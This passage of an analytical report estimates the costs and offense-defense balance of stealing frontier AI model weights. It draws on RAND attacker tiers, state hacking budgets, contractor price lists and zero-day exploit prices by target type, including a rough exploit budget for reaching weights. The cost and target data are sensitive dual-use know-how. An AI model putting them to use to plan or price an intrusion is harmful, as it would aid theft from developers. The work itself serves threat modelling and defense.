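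Other scholars have drawn opposite lessons from Stuxnet without adding up its costs. Slayton lists Lucas Kello among those who used it to show that attack is easy, and Jon Lindsay among those who used it to show that attack is difficult. Lindsay argues that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones and do little to help weak states catch up. If he is right, Stuxnet shows that two rich states could reach a well-isolated target by spending heavily, which is compatible with a θ far below 1. For example, if the attackers outspent Iran by ten to one, a θ of 0.1 would have given them even odds when m is 1.

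A single success is only weak evidence about θ. Even with Malone's ratio of 1 to 7.3 and an m of 1, the attackers would have had a 5% chance of success if θ were 0.38. By the usual 5% standard, Stuxnet's success would therefore rule out only values below 0.38. Even this conclusion is weakened because scholars chose to study Stuxnet after it had worked.

### Equal resources and extra dollars

In *Cyber Warfare*, Krepinevich (2012) called cyber competition offense-dominant and wrote that if both sides have equal resources, "the attacker will prevail." This is a claim about θ itself. Taken literally, it means that attacks at equal spending always succeed and θ is infinite. A more charitable reading is that θ exceeds 1. Neither reading gives a number to use in a model.

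Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, write that much of the debate relies on reasoned but largely unsubstantiated assertions. They do give a plausible reason for attackers to have an advantage. Even if both sides can find a flaw at the same cost, repairing every vulnerable network probably costs more than exploiting the flaw once. They also cite Colin Gray's counterargument that attackers need detailed and current intelligence, an expense that defenders do not share. The advantage from repair costs may be smaller for weight theft than for cyberattack in general, because a developer that keeps its weights on a small number of machines would have less to repair than a government with thousands of networks.

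They also discuss Martin Libicki's 2009 argument that offsetting another dollar of attack takes far more than another dollar of defense. In the ratio form, this means only that defenders already spend far more than attackers, and θ cannot be inferred from it. Libicki's evidence was US government spending on military network security, and he cautioned that such figures might reflect the relatively low level of cyber conflict up to that time.

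### Why a spending ratio is not θ

Each side's budget depends on what it stands to gain or lose, so even with better accounting, the ratio of the two budgets can be independent of θ.

Suppose a successful theft is worth V_A to the thief and costs the owner V_D, and both choose their spending at the same time. The thief maximizes qV_A − G, and the owner minimizes qV_D + H. Each side spends until its last dollar brings an expected return of exactly one dollar, which in the ratio form means:

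m·q(1 − q)·V_A = G

m·q(1 − q)·V_D = H

Dividing one equation by the other gives

G/H = V_A/V_D

The ratio of the two sides' budgets equals the ratio of their stakes because θ and m cancel. This holds as long as m is low enough for the two sides to settle on fixed budgets. For example, if m is 1, the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief, and a theft would cost the owner $5 billion, the owner spends five times as much as the thief.

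| θ | Attack spending | Defense spending | Ratio | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $83 million | $413 million | 1 to 5 | 9% |
| 5 | $250 million | $1,250 million | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| 50 | $83 million | $413 million | 1 to 5 | 91% |

Even an analyst who knew both sides' budgets and stakes exactly would need the success rate to tell a θ of 0.5 from a θ of 50, because both sides spend less when the outcome is nearly certain, whichever side is going to win.

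The order of moves makes some difference. If the owner commits first and m is 1, the thief responds by spending until H + θG = √(θHV_A). The owner, anticipating this, chooses H = V_D²/(4θV_A) if it is not worth deterring the thief completely. The ratio is then

G/H = 2V_A/V_D − 1/θ

With the same stakes as before, the owner deters any attack if θ is 2.5 or less. Above that, the owner spends $5 for each dollar the attacker spends when θ is 5, $2.63 when θ is 50, and $2.51 when θ is 500. A hundredfold increase in θ only halves the ratio, so a modest error in either budget, or in the stakes, would outweigh the effect of θ. For given stakes, the ratio also falls as θ rises, which is the reverse of what Malone's argument requires, since Malone treats heavy defense spending as a sign that attackers have the advantage.

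The result for simultaneous choices also holds in a very different model of attack and defense investment. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024; later published in *Economic Inquiry*) assumes that whichever side invests more at an entry point to a network wins there, which is the extreme case in which m is infinite. Both sides randomize their investments so that the opponent cannot win by investing slightly more. The attacker concentrates on one entry point, while the defender has to cover all of them.

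*Fortune Favors the Aggressor*, The Debrief's news article about the study, reports the finding that attack generally costs less than defense because networks have many ways in. This advantage does not appear in the ratio of attack spending to defense spending. Lillethun and Sharma's equilibrium implies that expected attack spending divided by expected defense spending equals the attacker's stake divided by the defender's, for any number of ways in and any difference in the two sides' unit costs. If stakes and unit costs are equal and there is one way in, each side spends half the stake on average, and the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. With five ways in, each side spends a tenth of the stake on average, and the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

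Real budgets may not reflect the stakes. According to Slayton, both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, about a hundred times what they spent. If they had equal stakes and chose their budgets simultaneously, they should have spent roughly equal amounts, but Slayton's estimates of their spending differ by a factor of about ten. Slayton thinks either side was unlikely to fixate on costs with so much at stake. Iran may also not have expected an attack on equipment that it kept off the internet. In either case, the ratio reflects Iran's expectations or planning more than the relative effectiveness of attack and defense.

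### AI can change θ without changing the ratio

AI could raise θ per dollar by making attack effort cheaper. But if the attacker and defender choose their budgets simultaneously, the ratio of those budgets would not change unless the stakes also changed. A large shift in advantage toward either side could therefore fail to show up in budget data.

Experts disagree about whether AI will shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the nature of cyber conflict, and examines how AI would affect each. It lists 44 expected effects and concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer.

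*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI may favor attackers because the most capable systems are expensive to run. Defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they protect, while attackers can concentrate them on one part of a target. Maschmeyer (2026), in *Deception and Detection*, expects defenders to gain more, because AI models are good at the pattern recognition that defense depends on but struggle with the creative deception that attack requires.

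The cost argument is weaker for a frontier developer, which already owns a lot of computing power and can prioritize the systems that hold its weights. Maschmeyer's argument depends on a limitation of AI models that may not last, and models have improved quickly since. Neither argument provides a value for θ, and both depend on questions that are better answered with trials than with budgets.

### Using the costs without the ratios

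The estimates of attack and defense costs are still useful separately. Lohn notes that estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, the difference between $1,000 and $1 billion, so a general figure for "a cyberattack" isn't useful in a model. A figure for a particular kind of operation is more informative. Slayton's estimate suggests that a top-priority state operation (OC5) that includes human spying and sabotage costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Malone's $4.7 million is closer to the cost of the programming team alone. The $72,000 figure for Estonia shows how little a disruptive attack can cost when the attackers don't need to break into any systems.

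Malone's defense figures are less useful because most of them were derived by applying American percentages to other countries' budgets or by assuming that every firm buys every product. A modeler would do better to start from what AI developers spend on defense.

An analyst needs a success rate from another source to turn such outlays into θ. Rearranging the odds equation gives θ = [q/(1 − q)]·(H/G)^m. Even if H and q are exact and m is known to be 1, a tenfold error in G in either direction would produce a tenfold error in θ. If m were 0.5, the same error in G would change θ by a factor of only about three, but an analyst would need evidence for that lower m.

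## What attackers spend, from amateurs to state operations

Estimating G requires deciding which kind of attacker to model and which of its costs to count. RAND's operational capacity (OC) tiers, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), help with the first decision. The tiers classify operations rather than organizations. A skilled hacker group that attacks many companies opportunistically counts as OC2, but the same group could count as OC3 if it concentrated on one company for months.

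| Tier | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget ceiling | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional's opportunistic attempt | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
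| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access, except for insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

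*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted these definitions unchanged, so the ceilings do not reflect how AI tools have changed the cost of an attack since 2024.

Each budget is an upper limit, so an OC5 operation could cost anything from just over $10 million to $1 billion. An analyst who needs a single figure can use the geometric midpoint, $100 million, which is a factor of ten from either end. Slayton's estimate for Stuxnet, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, falls in the upper part of this range.

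Dollars are a poor measure of insiders' effort, because a researcher who already works with the weights may need to spend almost nothing to take them. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them requires about as much investment as defending against crime syndicates, even though insiders have far fewer resources. A separate constant, like b₁ in Yu's version of the contest function, can represent insiders better than a value of G.

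### What RAND's feasibility scores measure

RAND also estimated how likely each tier is to succeed at single steps of a theft, rather than at a whole operation. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and break-ins. It interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

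The experts suggested scores, then commented on drafts, then discussed the scores at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are a rounded summary of these opinions, not an average, and the researchers disregarded opinions that known cases directly contradicted.

RAND defines a score of 1 as up to a 20% chance that one operation using one attack vector succeeds. Each higher score raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The counts of individual scores are below.

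| Tier | Average score | Vectors with a score of 4 or 5, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| OC2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| OC3 | 2.7 | 13 |
| OC4 | 3.4 | 18 |
| OC5 | 4.2 | 29 |

These numbers describe something much easier than stealing the weights, so they are not estimates of q, the chance of theft. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remain. Each score also describes the attacker in the tier who is best at that vector, so a single attacker may not have all the abilities that its tier's scores suggest.

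Three vectors score 3 for amateurs (OC1), which means each has about a 50% chance of success. If these were three independent ways to steal the weights, the formula for many paths would give an amateur with $1,000 a badly misleading 88% chance of success. The scores therefore cannot provide the probability of stealing weights from a well-defended AI developer. Estimating that would require the chance of completing every necessary step against that developer's own defenses.

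The scores, unlike breach records, keep the general standard of defense the same while the attacker's budget rises from $1,000 to $1 billion, so they contain some information about the decisiveness exponent m. If the chance of success is the midpoint of each score's band (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), the average log odds rise by 3.1 from OC1 to OC5 while log G rises by 13.8, so m is about 0.2 (3.1/13.8). This estimate is sensitive to the lowest score, which could represent almost any chance below 20%. If it represented 0.1%, m would be just under 0.5.

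These exponents are for one step. When success is unlikely, a theft that takes three independent steps has an exponent about three times as large, because the small probabilities multiply, so m would be roughly 0.7 to 1.4. This is a rough calculation from expert opinion, and it ignores that higher tiers also start with better infrastructure. It suggests that m = 1 is a reasonable central assumption and that the range should include values well below 1.

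RAND found much more agreement about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the attackers who pose the most serious threat to frontier weights. Opinions also varied little on purely digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains and human spies. Secrecy is one reason for the disagreement, since many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND lists several reasons why its assessments may underestimate the threat, including methods that only a few states know about. A calibration for state attackers should therefore use a wider range of success rates than one for criminals, with more of the extra width on the high side.

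In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five-point scale to score 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Their scores do not update the 2024 scores for weights, which are very large files and cannot leak in a short conversation as an insight can.

### Total cost or marginal cost

The second decision is which costs to count. States build tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, so the marginal cost of an operation (the cost of one more attack) can be far below the cost of carrying it out from scratch. RAND therefore warns that judging the feasibility of a state's attack by its from-scratch cost, as analysts often do, is misleading.

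Suppose a state spends $500 million a year on a hacking program that carries out 200 operations, an average of $2.5 million each. But if $400 million of that goes on tools, training and infrastructure the state would pay for anyway, one more operation costs only $0.5 million. A country that had to build the whole program for a single theft would pay $400.5 million. The table shows what each figure implies if operations succeed half the time against a $100 million defense.

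| Cost the analyst counts | G | θ if m = 1 | θ if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more operation | $0.5 million | 200 | 14 |
| Average operation | $2.5 million | 40 | 6.3 |
| Whole program for one operation | $400.5 million | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The same facts make the contest look heavily offense-dominant or defense-dominant, depending on an accounting choice.

Which cost figure a model should use depends on the decision being modeled. Marginal cost fits a state with an existing program that is deciding whether to target one more AI developer. Average cost is better for a government deciding how large its cyber forces should be over the next decade, because it will have to pay the fixed costs again. Total cost applies to a newcomer. A long-run race model in which countries choose how much to invest in theft should not use marginal cost, because that would treat the accumulated investment as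 free.

Reusing a tool still costs an established attacker something, because a closely monitored target may discover it and other potential victims can then block it. If a $5 million tool has a 20% chance of being exposed in an operation, the expected loss is $1 million. In the example, this would triple the marginal cost from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. An AI developer with good monitoring can therefore make an attack more expensive even without stopping it.

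Another common mistake is to set G to the cost per successful theft. If 200 operations cost $2.5 million each and half succeed, each success costs $5 million on average, but G should still be $2.5 million. The odds equation already accounts for the success rate through q, so including failures in G would count them twice.

### What US budgets reveal

The most detailed public figures on a state hacking program come from a classified US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops* reprints the Washington Post's account of it. A program called GENIE had a budget of $651.7 million to break into foreign networks and install hidden software, known as implants. According to the documents, GENIE was expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013.

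That works out at about $7,700 per implant. But GENIE's 1,870 staff had made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 implants active in 2011. Dividing the budget by the implants in full use gives about $77,000 per implant, ten times as much. Both figures are approximate because the budget and the 2011 counts come from different years. They suggest that getting into a machine was cheap compared with having people use the access. Neither figure is the cost of an operation, since one theft might require many implants, or just one that gives access to hundreds of other machines.

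The same documents record 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but that count leaves out most of what GENIE's budget paid for. US agencies define offensive operations as those that manipulate, disrupt or destroy information or computers. They classify copying information, which was most of GENIE's work, as exploitation, and a theft of weights would also count as exploitation. Dividing GENIE's budget by 231 therefore gives a figure, $2.8 million per operation, that is almost certainly wrong.

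More recent figures cover a much larger and more varied set of activities. Congress gave Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, about $2.7 billion for fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The command's director said it carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, which Nextgov (2026) reports was 25% more than the year before. Dividing the budget by the number of missions gives an average of at most $340,000 per mission. General Joshua M. Rudd's 2026 *Posture Statement* puts the budget under the command's control at nearly $4 billion, which would raise the average to about $500,000.

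Neither average is a good value for G, because the missions include defensive work and the command has not published how many were attacks or how large they were. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* quotes over 6,000 "successful operations" for 2024, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures.

The budgets are more useful for estimating how many expensive operations a state could afford. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) lists $5.4 billion for cyberspace operations, including training and defense. RAND reports at least $3.7 billion for 2020. For fiscal year 2027, MeriTalk reports a request of nearly $20.5 billion for all military cyber activities, up from $15.1 billion. A program of this size could afford a theft that cost $1 billion over several years, but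 it would be a major commitment.

Funding for automation is growing even faster. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) puts the latest request at $138 million. If the investment works, the marginal cost of an operation could fall while total spending rises, widening the gap between the two measures of G.

### North Korea's outlay and returns

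RAND also cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or around $400 million to $800 million a year. The estimate comes from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings, so it is old and uncertain, but it gives a rough idea of what a poor, determined state could pay for. An OC4 operation at its $10 million ceiling would take at most 2.5% of one year's spending. An OC5 operation at its $1 billion ceiling, spread over three years, would take 42% to 83% of each year's spending.

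*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), by the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, reports that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and more than $6 billion in total. If the old spending estimate still held, the 2025 thefts alone would have brought in at least $2.50 to $5 for every dollar spent. This is evidence that the program pays for itself, but we can infer little about θ from it, because the return depends on how much money the victims held and reflects neither failed attempts nor the victims' spending on security.

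### What a contractor charges

Contractor prices are closer to the cost of a single job. In February 2024, internal documents leaked from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese government agencies. Hotham and Teng (2024) reported a $55,000 fee for breaking into a Vietnamese government ministry. Dark Reading lists $15,000 for access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police, and up to $278,000 for certain personal information from social media accounts.

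The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon staff broadly supports these prices. It alleges that the company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. At times i-Soon had more than 100 employees, and it worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. Its entire staff was about the size of one OC4 team, but the price of each job was what RAND would expect an OC2 or OC3 operation to cost.

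The price of an attack can differ from what it costs the attacker. i-Soon charged inbox fees only for successes, so the fees had to cover failed attempts too. If one attempt in four succeeded and the company only broke even, a $55,000 fee would mean each attempt cost about $14,000. i-Soon also hacked some victims on its own initiative and then offered the data to different bureaus, so one buyer's payment may not have covered the whole cost of a job. The price list was not entirely reliable either. A New York Times story reprinted in the Star Tribune notes that software for spreading disinformation was priced at $100,000 while i-Soon's records listed it as "under maintenance".

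Low prices may also reflect competition. Dakota Cary, an analyst whom Dark Reading interviewed, took the $55,000 fee as a sign of plentiful supply, since many contractors offered similar services. This matters for a long-run model because a state that can hire from such a market doesn't have to build every capability itself.

The larger problem is selection, since prices exist for jobs that a contractor expected to complete. i-Soon's record against harder targets was worse. The indictment describes a failed attempt in 2017 to get into the US Defense Intelligence Agency's email, in which the company targeted more than 100 accounts. A $55,000 fee for hacking a Vietnamese ministry therefore gives little indication of what i-Soon would have charged to steal a frontier model's weights, or whether it would have accepted the job.

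### Choosing a figure for weight theft

Unit costs from budgets and price lists are too low for a model of weight theft because they are averages over many easy targets. Using $55,000 for G instead of $10 million would raise θ about 180-fold if m is 1. RAND's tiers are a better starting point because they describe a whole operation, though their budgets need checking against the cost of skilled staff.

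GENIE's budget provides a rough check. It comes to about $350,000 per staff member, including equipment and other expenses. The table applies that rate to RAND's staffing figures, taking "several months" as four months and "years" as three years.

| Tier | Staff time | Cost at GENIE's rate | RAND's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 3.3 person-years | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 person-years | $35 million | $10 million |
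| OC5 | 3,000 person-years | $1.05 billion | $1 billion |

The ceilings for OC3 and OC5 are close to the full cost of the staff, but the OC4 ceiling is less than a third of it. Either RAND has in mind states with lower wages, or its $10 million leaves out much of what the state already pays for. RAND's estimate that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year supports the second explanation. Separate teams would need more than 10,000 people, over five times GENIE's staff, so the operations probably share people and tools. China may be an exception, since RAND cites testimony by a former FBI director that implied it has more than 175,000 hackers.

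For an OC4 operation, a sensible range for G is therefore $1 million to $10 million at marginal cost, and up to about $35 million if the state's other expenses are included. For OC5, the range is $10 million to $1 billion. An analyst should calibrate the two tiers separately, because each needs its own success rate. Combining the success rate of a $1 billion operation with the cost of a $10 million one would overstate θ a hundredfold when m is 1.

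## What zero-day exploit prices say about the cost of an attack

Exploits are one of the few parts of an attack budget with published prices. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a system, or to gain more control over one the attacker has already entered. Attackers with enough skilled staff write their own, and others buy them. Some buyers offer several million dollars for a single product, but this covers only one of the things an attacker needs, not the full cost of an attack, G.

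### What the market sells, and to whom

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four products that published prices often mix together: a flaw, a working technique built on the flaw, an exploit chain (several exploits that together give full access to a target), and the access itself. i-Soon charged $55,000 for access to a Vietnamese ministry, so that price isn't comparable with the price of a chain.

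Different buyers want different products. Intelligence agencies buy exploit chains, often with a contract to keep them working. Surveillance companies buy one chain and license it to many governments. Ransomware gangs want access and will use a stolen password if it works as well as an exploit. Software makers and defensive programs buy flaws to fix them.

Brokers connect these buyers with the researchers who find flaws. Two former brokers put their commission at 15% to 17%, according to Ellis. One of them paid sellers a first installment once the exploit had passed testing and the rest over three to six months. Staged payment protects the buyer, who generally can't inspect an exploit before purchase, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026). D'Antoine writes from experience as head of the research firm Margin Research.

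In such a market, buyers can offer very different prices for the same product. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) reports that government agencies offered the researcher Charlie Miller between $10,000 and $80,000 for the same Linux flaw. The highest offer required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux. Miller eventually sold the exploit for $50,000.

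### Which prices to trust

The same compilation contains about 150 prices and ranks them by reliability in eight tiers. AI agents did part of the research, so the individual figures need checking, but the ranking is sensible. The table condenses the eight tiers to four.

| Evidence | Example | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records and leaked contracts | Eight hacking tools sold to the Russian broker Operation Zero | $1.3 million to $4 million in total | Few cases, mostly deals that went wrong |
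| Reporting with named sources | The FBI's purchase of a way into one iPhone, 2016 | $900,000 | One urgent buyer |
| Brokers' public offers | Zerodium for an Android chain, 2019 | Up to $2.5 million | Doesn't show that anyone received the money |
| | Crowdfense for an iPhone chain, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million | |
| | Operation Zero for a phone chain, 2023 | Up to $20 million | |
| Forum listings | A tool for getting into iCloud accounts, 2015 | $17,000 | An anonymous seller's asking price for a product that may not work |

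Even the best evidence supports more than one price. Peter Williams, a former general manager at the US defense contractor Trenchant, stole the eight tools from the company. U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports contracts worth $4 million, or $500,000 per tool. The compilation instead uses the $1.3 million that the court ordered Williams to forfeit, or about $162,000 per tool. Part of the difference may be installments that Williams never received.

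The compilation then compares $162,000 with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times what the broker actually paid. This comparison is misleading because the offer was for a complete exploit chain for a phone, whereas a Department of Justice release on the case describes the stolen goods as exploit components. The $20 million figure is still doubtful, because the broker's founder cut it to $2.5 million in 2025.

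Public offers can overstate or understate the price of an exploit. The compilation estimates that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums, so Crowdfense's iPhone offer might mean payments of $1.5 million to $4.9 million. But these are payments to researchers, and a thief who buys from a broker pays the broker's selling price. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of the market, cites one firm that said it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list. It also cites others who said that sellers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

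Forum listings are the weakest evidence. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes the security firm BI.ZONE's study of exploits on sale from January to October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours, but only a quarter of the exploits were advertised as working on current software, and the researchers offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

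### Prices for what a weight thief would need

The most famous prices are for phone exploits, but developers keep model weights on servers. More relevant products are exploits for servers, the virtualization software that separates users of a shared machine, employees' browsers, and edge devices (the firewalls and gateways between a company's network and the internet).

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles public price lists as they stood in early 2026. The table shows offers from the 2024 program of Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* also reports the program's main phone and browser offers.

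| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $5 million to $7 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| Common web servers | $500,000 |
| Virtualization software | $500,000 |
| Firefox, full chain | $300,000 |
| Business email and document servers | $250,000 |
| Greater control of a Linux or Windows machine | $100,000 |
| Firewalls and gateways from Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix | $100,000 |
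| Home and small-office routers | $50,000 |

An iPhone exploit chain therefore costs 50 to 70 times as much as a flaw in a leading firewall. TrendAI, which also runs a program that buys flaws to get them fixed, finds a similar pattern when it compares brokers' offers with its own contest prizes. Brokers offer about 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone chain but only two to five times the prize for a flaw in a small-office device.

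TrendAI concludes that edge-device flaws are underpriced for the access they give. A simpler explanation for the low prices is that these flaws are easier to find, since competition among sellers pushes a price toward the cost of production, however useful the product is to the buyer. RAND found that flaws in business IT infrastructure lasted 1,115 days on average, longer than flaws in other kinds of software, which also suggests that exploits for these systems cost less to develop. If so, the low prices reflect weak defense in the devices that connect many networks to the internet.

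A rough budget of one exploit each for a firewall, a web server, virtualization software and Linux comes to $1.2 million at these prices. That is more than the $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation, but 12% of the OC4 ceiling and about 1% of a $100 million OC5 operation. A real theft might need fewer exploits or more, but for state attackers, exploits are probably a small part of the total cost. The US intelligence budget that Snowden leaked supports this. It set aside $25.1 million for buying software flaws, about 4% of what the GENIE hacking program received.

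### What a price includes and leaves out

Exclusivity can account for a large part of the price. In one 2024 forum listing in the compilation, the seller wanted about $30,000 for a Fortinet exploit that other customers could also buy, and $60,000 for sole ownership. Buyers also pay more for an exploit that works reliably, avoids detection and is likely to last.

The best historical evidence on exploit lifetimes and production costs comes from Ablon and Bogart, who analyzed more than 200 exploits that one group of developers collected between 2002 and 2016. After discovery, an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is more relevant to a thief without its own researchers.

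They also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. This figure may be a poor estimate of the replacement rate, because a constant loss of 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9. It is the median over one-year periods, and the rate varied widely between them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that the collection is small and may be unusual.

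Ablon and Bogart estimated the labor cost of an exploit at about $30,000, based on a developer's salary of $150,000, overheads of 40%, a month to find a flaw and 22 days to turn it into an exploit. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer. However, their estimate leaves out failed searches. The search accounts for about $17,000 of the $30,000, so if only one search in three succeeds, the cost rises to $64,000 and much of the apparent profit disappears.

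An exploit is worth more to its buyer than the price paid. A government that would have paid $2 million for an exploit may get it for $500,000 because several sellers compete. The price then doesn't show how much more the government would pay if the exploit became scarce.

The largest cost missing from exploit prices is the work that follows the purchase. Software updates can break an exploit, so someone has to keep repairing it. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. Three years of maintenance would cost more than the chain itself. The attacker also has to study the target, find the weights, copy a very large file and avoid detection. The staff who do this work account for most of G in the estimates for RAND's higher tiers.

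### Strong defense or strong demand

Crowdfense's iPhone offer in 2024 was at least ten times Zerodium's standard offer of $500,000 in 2015. Better iPhone security may explain only part of the increase. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites people in the industry who attribute rising prices to better security, but it also lists usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the availability of substitutes as influences on price.

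Sales figures would help separate the two explanations. As prices rose, the number of working chains sold should have fallen if better security was the main cause, or increased if demand was. Brokers don't publish sales figures, and the price alone doesn't show which was the main cause.

Estimates of G depend on why exploit prices rise. Better security raises costs for every attacker, including a state that writes its own exploits, while strong demand raises costs mainly for attackers who buy them. When demand rises, a state with its own researchers still pays them the same wages, although it gives up more by not selling their exploits. Analysts who treat a price rise caused by demand as evidence of better security will overestimate G for the most capable attackers and therefore underestimate θ.

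### Spreading the price over many operations

An attacker can often use one exploit against several targets, so an analyst should divide its price by the expected number of uses. A $3 million exploit chain used in 15 operations adds $200,000 to the cost of each. Attacking targets with good monitoring raises the cost per operation, because they are more likely to expose the exploit chain before the attacker can use it again.

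The number of uses also depends on how long the exploit would last anyway. At ten operations a year, a $3 million chain would add about $43,000 to each operation if it lasted 6.9 years, and $214,000 if it lasted 1.4 years. Maintenance can cost as much as the purchase. At Ellis's illustrative $200,000 a month, keeping the chain working for 18 months would cost $3.6 million. Over the 15 operations in that period, maintenance would add $240,000 to each and the purchase price $200,000, for a total of $440,000 per operation.

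As with other fixed costs, the full price belongs in G only if the attacker buys the chain for a single theft. If m is 1 and the attacker's other costs are $1 million per operation, counting the full $3 million instead of a $200,000 share would lower the estimate of θ by a factor of 3.3.

### When AI finds flaws for both sides

AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test in which generally available models searched for one critical Chrome flaw that was not in their training data. An early attempt used $350 of computing without finding it. By July 2026 finding it cost $43, and by September about $4. However, Xint chose a target that it knew contained a flaw, whereas an attacker also pays for searches where there is nothing to find.

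Attackers still have to combine flaws into a working exploit chain, but this is getting faster too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used AI assistance to build a Chrome chain from three flaws in six days. Google has since fixed all three.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI reduces the cost of unconfirmed findings more than the cost of working exploit chains, because someone still has to check the findings. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $4 each, a specialist spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, and 10% turn out to be real. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,040, and making the searches free would save only $40 of that. This argument will weaken as AI takes over the checking, and XBOW's result suggests that AI can already help with later stages.

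It is too early to see the effect of AI models on exploit prices. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding valuable flaws has not become a commodity, since brokers still offer up to $9 million for a phone exploit chain although an AI search costs pennies. But Crowdfense was already offering $9 million in 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of how the market has responded to the models of 2026. Ellis expects the market to split into expensive exploit chains for well-protected products and cheap tools for everything else.

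Other evidence suggests that exploits can lose their value quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 alone, according to Pesoli and colleagues. D'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if it targets software that AI models examine so heavily that others will probably soon find the same flaw. A half-day is as useful as any other zero-day at first, but its owner has to use it quickly.

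It is also harder to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the public fix was available. Fixes have not sped up as much. Ellis cites a median of about 15 days between the first public attack on a zero-day and its fix, a modest improvement on earlier years.

Until users install the fix, attackers have a cheap substitute for a zero-day. In Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026), an AI model that anyone can download tried to build exploits for flaws that already had fixes, at a median cost of about $25. Some of its successes only crashed the software, so $25 is not the price of a working attack. Still, a developer that takes weeks to install updates may face attackers who don't need to buy zero-days.

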